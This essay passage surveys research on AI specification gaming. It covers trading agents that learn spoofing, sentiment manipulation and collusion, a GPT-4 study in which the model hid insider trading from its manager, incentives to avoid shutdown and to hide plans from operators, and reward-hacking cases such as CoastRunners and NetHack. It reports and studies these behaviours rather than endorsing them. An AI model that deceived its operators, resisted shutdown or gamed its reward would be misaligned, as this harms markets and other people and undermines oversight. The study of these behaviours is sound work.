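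Byrd's experiment shows that a profit motive alone can lead a learning agent to an illegal tactic. It provides less evidence about how likely this is in a real market, because he first made sure that spoofing would be profitable in the simulated market and gave the agent the actions it needed to spoof.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a later study in which a learning agent controlled a large language model (LLM), a small one from Meta's Llama family. About every 30 seconds, the agent produced two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell. A program converted the second into a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and prompted the LLM to write a social media post about the stock in that mood. A second trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute and traded in line with the prevailing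 mood. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and nobody told it what either number did.

Byrd ran 180 trials without the agent's posts and 180 with them, using recorded orders for nine stocks and funds. The agent's average profit rose from about $533 a day without the posts to about $803 with them, and profit rose for seven of the nine stocks and funds. The second trader's losses grew by 14%. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to set the mood of its posts so that the second trader would move prices in its favour. The reward had no term for whether the posts were true, and one post cited a sale of 10,000 shares that never took place.

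These results are weaker than those on spoofing. Daily profits varied by more than $1,000 from trial to trial for eight of the nine symbols, so luck could account for part of the difference. Byrd also measured the profits on the same hour of trading that the agent had trained on. The second trader followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to distrust the posts, whereas a human reader might.

### Language models as traders

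The language model in the 2025 study only wrote the posts, but other researchers have let language models make the trades. In an early example, *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio under pressure to perform well. The model received an inside tip about a lucrative trade. It acted on the tip despite being told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

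GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the case fits Taylor's example only in part. The information the model received included the disapproval, so the operators had not left the concern out of their instructions, but the model gave it too little weight.

Traders or firms can also earn more by colluding, which means holding back from competing with each other. This harms the people they trade with, whose losses are again missing from the colluders' objectives. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that learning traders can collude without an agreement. When prices contain little random noise, the traders learn to punish a rival that trades too aggressively. Otherwise, a flaw in how they learn makes them trade too cautiously. When an aggressive order does badly by chance, they treat it as a mistake and stop trying such orders.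 *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this kind of collusion "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in efficient markets.

The two kinds of collusion differ in the same way as strategies B and C. Punishment is a means of keeping profits high, while excessive caution raises profits by accident. Profits alone can't distinguish them, so Tran and Yu (2026) devised a test in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copy a simulated market while it is running, force one trader in the copy to deviate from its collusive behavior for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and in the original. If the traders are enforcing a cartel, the rival should retaliate.

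Tran and Yu's main trading market has two traders who know what an asset is worth and a price that moves against them as they trade more. A perfect cartel would earn 9/8 of the competitive profit. Traders using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method in Byrd's first study, went 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel level. Yet when one trader deviated from this behavior, it profited and its rival never reacted. A learner that optimized only for the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less. Tran and Yu attribute this to the learning flaw that Dou, Goldstein and Ji had described.

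Tran and Yu found no retaliation among language-model traders either, unless they told the models to retaliate. Without further training, these traders earned no more than the competitive profit. Tran and Yu also trained a very small model against copies of itself, and in one market it earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. It had only learned to order the amount that its prompt gave as the asset's value, and it did the same when it traded alone.

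In a separate price-setting game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did respond to a rival, matching its 10% price cut in full. But GPT-5.2's prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models wrote about them too but never retaliated, so what a model writes about its strategy is poor evidence of what it will do.

These results suggest that a language-model trader is currently more likely to harm a market by accident than by design. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also supports this. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, markets of language models settled on the competitive price less well than markets of people did. But Tran and Yu warn that their results don't rule out collusion by such agents, and they did not test the most advanced models from developers other than OpenAI.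 *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, calls flash crashes plausible when high-frequency agents interact, but says that the field lacks studies of the agents' combined market impact at scale.

### The Bank of England's warning

Central bankers have considered something very close to strategy C. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England committee that monitors risks to the UK financial system warned that advanced trading models with more autonomy "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit", and might then act to make such events more likely. It added that manipulation or collusion could emerge without the human manager intending or knowing about it.

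The committee was also concerned about accidents. If many firms use similar models, they may hold similar positions and all sell at once when prices fall, which makes the fall worse. A risk that is small at each firm can also be large for the market. For example, if 100 firms each followed strategy B and their 1% risks were independent, the chance of at least one crash would be about 63%. The Bank noted that firms may lack the information or the incentive to consider effects on the wider market, and called the firms "outcome agnostic from a system perspective". The firms that would give a trading agent its objective may therefore already ignore these effects in their own decisions.

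The warning describes a possible future, and the Bank cited no case of a model acting to cause a crisis. At the time, autonomous trading models did not appear to be widely used. Firms that used neural networks for trading mostly ran them within fixed rules and kept a person involved. In the Bank's latest survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank gave scarce data and unpredictable behaviour as reasons for the slow progress, and both could change.

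### Do markets already restrain such an agent?

Real traders face limits, as a trader might object to Taylor's example, but those limits don't make a profit-maximizing agent count other people's losses. The price impact of large orders and fines for illegal manipulation enter the agent's utility because they change its profit. Trading halts by exchanges and risk caps set by firms mostly narrow what it can do.

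Price impact is usually a cost to traders, since buying many shares quickly pushes up the price they have to pay and gives them a reason to slow down. But it can also be a source of profit. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a simulated market in which the lasting effect of an order on the price grows much more slowly than the order's size. With the paper's numbers, an order for 20 shares moves the price only about 1.35 times as far as an order for one. A trader can therefore push the price up with 20 small purchases and then sell everything in one order. The single sale carries an extra cost that grows with its size, but the round trip can still be profitable on average.

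The researchers gave a learning agent 500 practice runs of 21 steps each and required it to end each run with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last. In later tests, it made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were fairly calm. At the highest volatility, which the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's share price, neither the agent nor any other method made a reliable profit. This was the most realistic of the three settings, so ordinary market noise may be a better protection than the price impact itself. The agent's behaviour also depended partly on how the researchers wrote its reward. When they reversed a sign in the formula, the agent sold first instead of buying.

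*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a slower kind of manipulation. The researchers put one large trader among 20,000 small ones who tended to follow recent price moves, and used an evolutionary search to find the behaviour that earned the large trader the highest return over 2,000 trading days. The large trader learned to buy for about 26 days, push up the price for about 38 days, partly by buying and selling at the same time, and then sell over about 130 days. It repeated this cycle about nine times, earning an average return of 37.7%. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, the cycles disappeared when price impact was proportional to order size. So whether price impact restrains or rewards a trader depends on its exact form.

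The law can enter the agent's utility through fines. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) tests this in a small decision model where a trader moves step by step towards a target for its portfolio. Each trade initially costs 1 point, and a spoofing trade can clear an obstacle that stands for a shortage of willing buyers or sellers. From one position, the trader needs two steps to reach the target if it spoofs and four if it trades honestly. When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in most positions. When the cost of spoofing rose to 4.53 points, only honest trades were optimal. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well. Even with only a 10% chance of clearing the obstacle, spoofing was still optimal in several positions.

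Suppose, for the three strategies in the table, that regulators catch one manipulator in ten and impose a fine whether or not the manipulation worked. The fine would have to exceed $145 million for C to score below B. The CFTC reached a record $920 million settlement in a spoofing case in 2020. But if the firm could pay no more than $50 million, C would still score 12.5, well ahead of B. The fine also has no effect on an agent that learned in a simulator without regulators, unless someone adds it to the reward.

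A fine for manipulation would still leave B ranked highest, because B involves no manipulation. Even spoofing might not be punishable if the agent learned it by itself, because US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order, and the CFTC has said that reckless trading does not count. Byrd suggests that such inadvertent spoofing may not currently be a violation.

Circuit breakers are rules that pause trading or limit how far prices can move. They helped in 2010, when an automatic five-second pause in the futures market came just before prices began to recover. Suppose circuit breakers reduced both the cost of a crash and the agent's winnings from it in the table by nine-tenths. C would then earn $4 million or lose $5 million, for an expected loss of $0.5 million, so the agent would instead choose B, whose profit doesn't depend on a crash. B's true utility would improve from −97 to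 −7, which is still worse than A's.

Circuit breakers are also a poor defence against manipulation that takes months. Zhou and colleagues simulated a market in which prices could not move more than 10% in a day. Removing this limit barely changed the large trader's average return, which rose from 36.7% to 37.6%.

Firms set risk limits mainly to protect themselves. A rule against any strategy that could lose more than $4 million would exclude C, which can lose $5 million. B would pass, because it never loses the firm any money. If the agent's utility also counted the firm's losses on its other investments in a crash, the agent would prefer A to B only if those losses would exceed $200 million. A firm that had bet on falling prices elsewhere would gain from the crash, and its agent would have even more reason to choose B.

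## Why the danger grows with capability

Taylor predicts that unintended solutions could become dangerous in very capable AI systems. This prediction rests on four claims, each of which holds only under certain conditions: a more capable agent has more options, predicts their results better, carries out difficult plans more reliably, and does more damage when its objective is wrong.

### More options and better forecasts

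An extra option can't make a maximizer worse off by its own utility function, because the maximizer can always ignore it, but it can make other people worse off. A trading agent that only knows how to trade safely picks strategy A, which has a true utility of 1 (in millions of dollars). If it learns to trade heavily, it switches to B, and true utility falls to −97. If it also learns to bet on a crash and can cause that crash half the time, it switches to C, and true utility falls to −4,982.5. The agent's expected profit rises with each switch.

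But this depends on which options the agent discovers. Suppose it also finds D, a harmless strategy that earns $20 million. It will prefer D to C, whose expected profit is $17.5 million, and the operators will be better off than they were with the less capable agent. More options do harm only if the ones with the highest proxy utility tend to be bad for people.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a version of a standard result for decisions that depend on a yes-or-no unknown: better information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff, because the decision-maker can choose a different action for each forecast. The result covers only the decision-maker's own payoff.

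For example, suppose an attempt to cause a crash works only on the one day in ten when the market is fragile, and the agent can't tell which days those are. C then has an expected profit of −$0.5 million, so the agent follows B every day. If it learns to recognize fragile days, it can follow C on those days and B on the rest. Its average daily profit rises from $3 million to $6.7 million, and the expected daily loss to other people rises from $100 million to $1,090 million.

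### A small gain in skill

Strategy C wins $40 million with probability p and otherwise loses $5 million, so its expected profit in millions of dollars is 40p − 5(1 − p) = 45p − 5. A more skilful agent has a higher p.

| Chance that C works | C's expected profit | Strategy the agent picks | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.75 | B | −97 |
| 15% | 1.75 | B | −97 |
| 20% | 4 | C | −1,996 |
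| 50% | 17.5 | C | −4,982.5 |
| 90% | 35.5 | C | −8,964.5 |

C overtakes A when p passes 13.3% and B when p passes 17.8%. The utility function doesn't change as p rises, so the agent is as indifferent to a crash when p is 5% as when it is 90%, but at 5% that indifference doesn't lead it to cause one on purpose.

An operator who watched the agent while p rose from 5% to 17% would see it follow B the whole time, and might reasonably conclude that it had no tendency to crash markets. One more percentage point of skill would then raise the expected loss to other people from $100 million to about $1.8 billion. The jump is this large partly because there are only three strategies; with many strategies between B and C, the agent might move through them gradually.

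A good honest strategy, such as D, also delays the switch to C. The agent then chooses C only when p exceeds 55.6%, and it would never choose C if D earned more than $40 million. So greater skill is most worrying where it improves harmful plans faster than harmless ones.

### Competence and reach

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the worst outcomes come from competence. In one example, an AI agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Random actions would probably cause only minor disruptions, because it takes some skill even to write a code change that the grid's engineers would accept. A very capable agent with a flawed objective could get many changes accepted.

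A humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images will do everything it can to bring about the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world may look nothing like ours. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe while a capable agent's pursuit of a fixed proxy is catastrophic. They also prove that limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. One of their conditions is that the current world is much better for people than they could expect it to be if someone optimized it for an arbitrary goal.

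The damage a system with a wrong objective does depends heavily on how much money, access and authority its operators give it, as well as on its competence. A brilliant trader with $1,000 can't crash a market, but the far simpler selling program of May 2010 may have helped to do so because its order was so large. Operators will probably give more money, access and authority to systems that perform well.

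### Selecting for error

An agent that compares more options applies more optimization pressure, which means it selects more strongly for high proxy utility and therefore also for errors in the proxy. Suppose each option's proxy utility is its true value plus an error, and that the value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with very high proxy utility will then usually have both a high true value and a large error in its favour.

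| Options compared | Average score of the best | Part that is value | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero, the expected value of an option with score s is

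s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Equal variances give one half. If the error's variance were nine times the value's, only a tenth of the score would be value.

This is a mild problem. The operators get less value than the score indicated, and the shortfall grows as the agent compares more options, but the value they get still rises. If all errors were like this, a more capable agent would disappoint its operators without harming them.

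The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. The normal-plus-normal example is the one they call regressional, which they write no one can avoid with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest form to beat, since an agent can use probability theory to discount high scores. Both can be right, because halving every score corrects the agent's expectations but leaves the same option ranked first.

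Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. The measure tracks the goal over the range people have observed, but optimization pushes the world out of that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds what they were built for, so the usual relationship between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds. According to the essay, this kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

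In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't change the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure, as in the standard story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Failures caused by omitted concerns are mostly extremal. Gao and colleagues liken extremal failures to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which reduces whatever its proxy omits to the lowest possible level. Ordinary farming leaves some water for the fish, so the harvest is a tolerable guide to the farm's health until someone optimizes the harvest hard enough to empty the river.

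### When the error has a heavy tail

Even simple independent errors can be worse than the table suggests if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose value still follows the bell curve, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. On average, one option in 100 then has an error above 10, while practically none has a value above 10, so a score above 10 is almost certainly due to error.

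With these numbers, options that score above 3 have an average value of about 0.85. The average falls to about 0.2 for options that score above 10 and to about 0.02 for those above 100, which is hardly better than the average of 0 that an agent would get by choosing blindly.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the options above a threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that Goodhart's law is very weak when the error is normally distributed, but that score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores when the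 error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

Despite its name, catastrophic Goodhart leaves the operators no worse off than if nobody had optimized. A worse outcome requires some further link between a high score and harm, such as competition for the same resources.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, and measure the distance with KL divergence. One might hope this penalty keeps the language model away from the reward model's worst errors.

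Limiting a language model's KL divergence from the original model may not limit its average reward when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the model gives an answer with a reward above a million once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves normally. That raises its average reward by at least 100. If the chance of a reward above x was originally 1/x², the KL divergence is only about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of what it takes to generate two answers and keep the better one. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can be made arbitrarily high while the divergence goes to zero.

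They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a language model looked approximately normally distributed. A search for word sequences with unusually high scores found none high enough to cause the problem, but it could not cover all of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences.

Light tails are reassuring only if the error is independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't. They construct a case in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. The error averages zero and has a light tail, but as the threshold rises, almost every option above it is a middling one with a large positive error, and the value gained vanishes again. A grader who recognizes brilliant essays but rates ordinary ones erratically would have this problem after reading enough ordinary essays.

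Developers can prevent heavy-tailed reward by capping it, but the capped reward may leave out something they care about. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped reward would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. If reward stopped changing beyond a gain or loss of $3 million, losing $300 million would reduce it no more than losing $3 million.

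### Means to almost any end

A capable agent may also try to stay in operation or acquire resources. Philosophers call such aims instrumental, because the agent pursues them as means to something else. Suppose the trading agent cares about its total profit over the next 20 days. If it earns $3 million a day, being switched off today would cost it $60 million. If it has become skilful enough to earn $17.5 million a day, being switched off would cost it $350 million. Its incentive to avoid being switched off has grown with its skill, even though no one gave it the goal of surviving. An agent that cared only about today's profit would lose at most one day's profit.

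*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) builds on a 2021 theorem about how common such incentives are. It illustrates the theorem with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and in the other four the player has to stay alive to reach the best outcome.

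The argument works by counting utility functions. For every utility function that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's gives two functions that favour survival. "Seeking power" here means moving to states from which an agent could do well under many different reward functions, usually because more outcomes are reachable from those states.

The 2021 theorem applied to optimal agents that could observe everything in their environment. Turner and Tadepalli show that neither optimality nor full observation is necessary. Their result applies to any retargetable decision procedure, roughly one that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by permuting its settings. If n different permutations redirect it to the larger set, at least n times as many settings favour that set as favour the smaller one. A procedure that picks the same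 action regardless of its settings isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't cover it.

The theorem gives a count of settings, not the probability that developers will choose any of them. Two-thirds of the orderings in the Pac-Man example favour survival, but designers don't pick orderings at random and could choose one that favours being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that trained agents may not optimize their reward at all. They describe the idea that agents would take control away from people as speculation, and that behaviour goes far beyond keeping a cherry within reach.

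Still, the counting argument matters more for an incomplete utility function than for a carefully chosen one. If designers gave no thought to shutdown, nothing in the function favours it, and most things the function could reward are easier to achieve while the agent is running. Money, computing power and access are similarly useful for most purposes, and an agent that acquires them may divert them from things people care about that its function omits. A capable agent may in this way gain more influence than its operators gave it.

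### Experiments with stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how capability affects reward hacking. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them by the true reward. Agents with larger neural networks earned less true reward on five of the nine proxies, and on four of these the drop was abrupt.

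In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down. Average commute time also went up, because the stopped car never arrived.

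One of the COVID proxies had the kind of omission Taylor described. It counted public health and the economy but not political cost. The larger network learned to impose restrictions early, before the public could see many people falling ill. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward fell because early restrictions would be unpopular.

A gradual increase in skill can abruptly change an agent's behaviour, as it does when the trading agent switches at 17.8%. A harmful plan scores badly until the agent can carry it out well enough, and then it scores best. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends isn't enough to catch every case of reward hacking.

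They also varied capability in ways other than network size, and some of these correspond to the separate claims behind Taylor's prediction. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell. When they gave the COVID agent better information through more random testing, true reward fell only slightly. In the Atari game, longer training first improved both rewards, then lowered the true reward. The traffic result gives some support to the claim about precise execution, and the COVID result gives only weak support to the claim about prediction. Each comes from a single task.

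Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew. In the Atari game, one of these proxies rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the normal game score. Better agents survived longer and so scored more. The type of flaw also seems to have mattered. True reward fell with only one of the four proxies that just gave a concern the wrong weight, but with four of the five that replaced a concern or measured only part of the situation. This pattern is suggestive, but Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves, and nine cases are too few to estimate how often real proxies fail.

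Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how true reward changes as a language model optimizes harder against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the scores of a large reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those scores, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They then optimized against each proxy, either by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, or by reinforcement learning.

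The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results:

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it down. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero only at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

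"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and most of the eventual decline in gold score to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues found this decline puzzling, since independent, light-tailed errors should not cause one. They think the most likely explanation is that answers with high error tend to have low value.

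More capability did not always make the problem worse in these experiments. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. With larger reward models, the gold score declined less. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes of language model, both from the GPT-3 series, and judged them too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

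### What later work corrects

Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support a simple rule that stronger models game their objectives more. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long programming tasks with some visible tests and some hidden ones, and measured reward hacking as the gap between the two scores. Almost all of the agents did well on the visible tests, but models with more general ability did better on the hidden ones, so their gap was smaller. Even the strongest models still had a gap. General ability was measured only coarsely, by scores on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU.

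This fits the trading example when strategy D is included. A weak coding agent may only be able to pass the visible tests with code that works for little else. A stronger one can write the program the operators wanted, which also passes those tests. Added capability can therefore reduce gaming as long as the honest solution scores as well as the shortcut. But the proxy still gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest solution.

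*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several model sizes and two reward designs. Larger models hacked their rewards less often, but hacking didn't disappear. With the weaker design, the reward signal still pointed the wrong way on average for a model with 32 billion parameters. A model of the same size with the better design and clean data had the lowest hacking rate in the comparison, 11.9%. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering exploited a deliberately faulty reward sooner than others, though both kinds eventually exploited it almost as much as they could.

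Larger reward models also help less reliably than Gao and colleagues' results might suggest. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other exploited a known weakness. The models preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time on average. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than some models less than half its size. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues varied size within a single family of models trained on the same data.

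The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests, as part of a hypothesis, that the type of gaming changes as models improve. Weaker models pick up surface features that graders like, such as length or politeness, while more capable ones may manipulate the grader or rewrite the tests. If so, gaming could become less frequent while the cases that remain become more serious. A benchmark that only counts failures would not settle whether this is true.

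### Would it know what we meant?

Understanding people well does not necessarily stop an AI system from gaming its specification. A system capable of engineering a market crash would presumably know that its operators didn't want one, but it could still cause one.

Learning more doesn't fix an expected utility maximizer's incomplete utility function, because knowledge changes the agent's probabilities and leaves its utilities as they were. If the trading agent learns that a crash would horrify its operators, it can predict their reaction more accurately, but that reaction doesn't change the $17.5 million profit from C. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent knows its environment and maximizes a proxy that stays the same whatever it learns.

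Knowing what the operators want can even make the agent more dangerous. If they would cancel the trade on discovering the plan, their disapproval affects the agent's profit, so the agent has a reason to hide the plan from them. Understanding them better helps it do this.

The objection is more convincing for systems that don't maximize a fixed proxy. *SpecBench* attributes its results partly to stronger models being better at inferring what lies behind the specification and the tests. In those systems, understanding seems to affect their behavior as well as their predictions. It is unclear whether that would continue under much stronger optimization.

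Knowledge also helps a maximizer's operators if the utility function gives weight to what they meant. Suppose it deducts $20 million from any plan the operators would object to if they understood it, and that they would object to B and C. At p = 50%, C scores −2.5, B scores −17 and A still scores 1, so the agent trades safely. Understanding the operators better makes this agent safer, because it recognizes more of the plans they would reject. But the deduction has to be large enough for the agent's skill. Once p passes 57.8%, C scores higher than A even after the $20 million deduction, and only a deduction of more than $39 million rules out C at every level of skill.

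If the deduction applies only to plans the operators complain about, the agent can avoid it by making sure they never find out.

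## Unintended solutions found by trained AI systems

One of the best-known unintended solutions comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and ran into other boats, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

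The score did not count finishing the race. The researchers got a useless racer and a misleading score, but no one outside the game was harmed.

Other researchers had similar stories, and in April 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind discussed a collection of them in a blog post, *Specification gaming*. Osei (2026) points out in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* that such catalogues are mostly observational. Someone trains a system for another purpose and discovers the shortcut afterwards.

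Osei instead built a task with a known gap between the proxy and the true reward. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or put a rug over it. The proxy counts the squares that a cheap sensor doesn't read as dirty, so a square with a rug over the dirt counts as clean. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. After 500 practice runs on the proxy, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

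The agent could have scored about as well by cleaning properly as by hiding the dirt. Osei wrote a policy by hand that does this, and it averaged 23.9 on the proxy over 20 random layouts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, by contrast, scores higher by sacrificing what its proxy omits. Covering dirt with the rug takes one action, while delivering it takes a long sequence of them, so an agent that learns by trial and error is likely to discover covering first. Leaving a concern out of the proxy can therefore do damage even when respecting that concern would barely lower the score. Osei trained the agent on a single layout, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

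### Flawed rewards and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. The people involved recounted 16 of the cases for the first time. The paper separates systems that exploit a flaw in the reward from systems that exploit a weakness in the environment, such as a bug in a simulator.

The reward was flawed in CoastRunners and also in an experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units but not for winning the battle. Some of those units have shields that grow back, and the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again.

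People judged a simulated robot hand by watching short video clips and picking the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The reward was human approval, which left out whatever the camera couldn't show. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

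Two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek exploited flaws in their simulated environment. In an early version, the playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, hiders found an angle at which they could push ramps out through the boundary, and seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into shelters. The reward for staying hidden or finding the hiders was what the researchers wanted, but they had assumed that the simulated world would rule out such tricks.

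Agents trained on StarCraft II also earned reward in an unintended way, by learning to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program, which was quite good at winning, then took over their army. Researchers saw the reward rising and had thought the agents were learning to fight.

The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary. Dharna and colleagues write that if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving, the case would have belonged with the flawed rewards, so the classification depends partly on the repair. The difference would hardly matter to an expected utility maximizer, because in both kinds of case the operators care about something that doesn't affect the agent's score. It does matter to whoever has to fix the problem, because changing the boundary removes an option, while a penalty only makes it less attractive.

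A search run on physical hardware can exploit more than the limited number of weaknesses in a simulator. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a real electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but its output was unstable. It was working as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring function checked the signal for only two thousandths of a second at a time and did not check where it came from.

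### When the system knows more about the world

None of these systems had learned what people generally want from a boat race or a circuit. Large language models have learned a lot about this from human writing, but Dharna and colleagues found similar failures in work that uses these models.

Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, using a language model's judgments of what counts as progress. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The program that checked for success recorded a 40% success rate, which was unprecedented, but the agent had stayed on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so that monsters changed their appearance at every step. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program counted this as success.

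Earlier methods had not found this loophole. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their agent found it because it explored the game more thoroughly. That would fit the claim that more capable agents discover more options, but it is only one case.

Better knowledge can also make a shortcut less attractive by giving the agent a better option, like the harmless strategy D in the trading example. OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft, then rewarded it for obtaining items such as a crafting table. A glitch in the game makes an item appear in the player's inventory although the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The reward function counted these phantom items, so the agent learned to produce them. A version with extra training on the opening minutes of human games instead made a real table, used it to make tools and earned much more reward than the glitch could provide.

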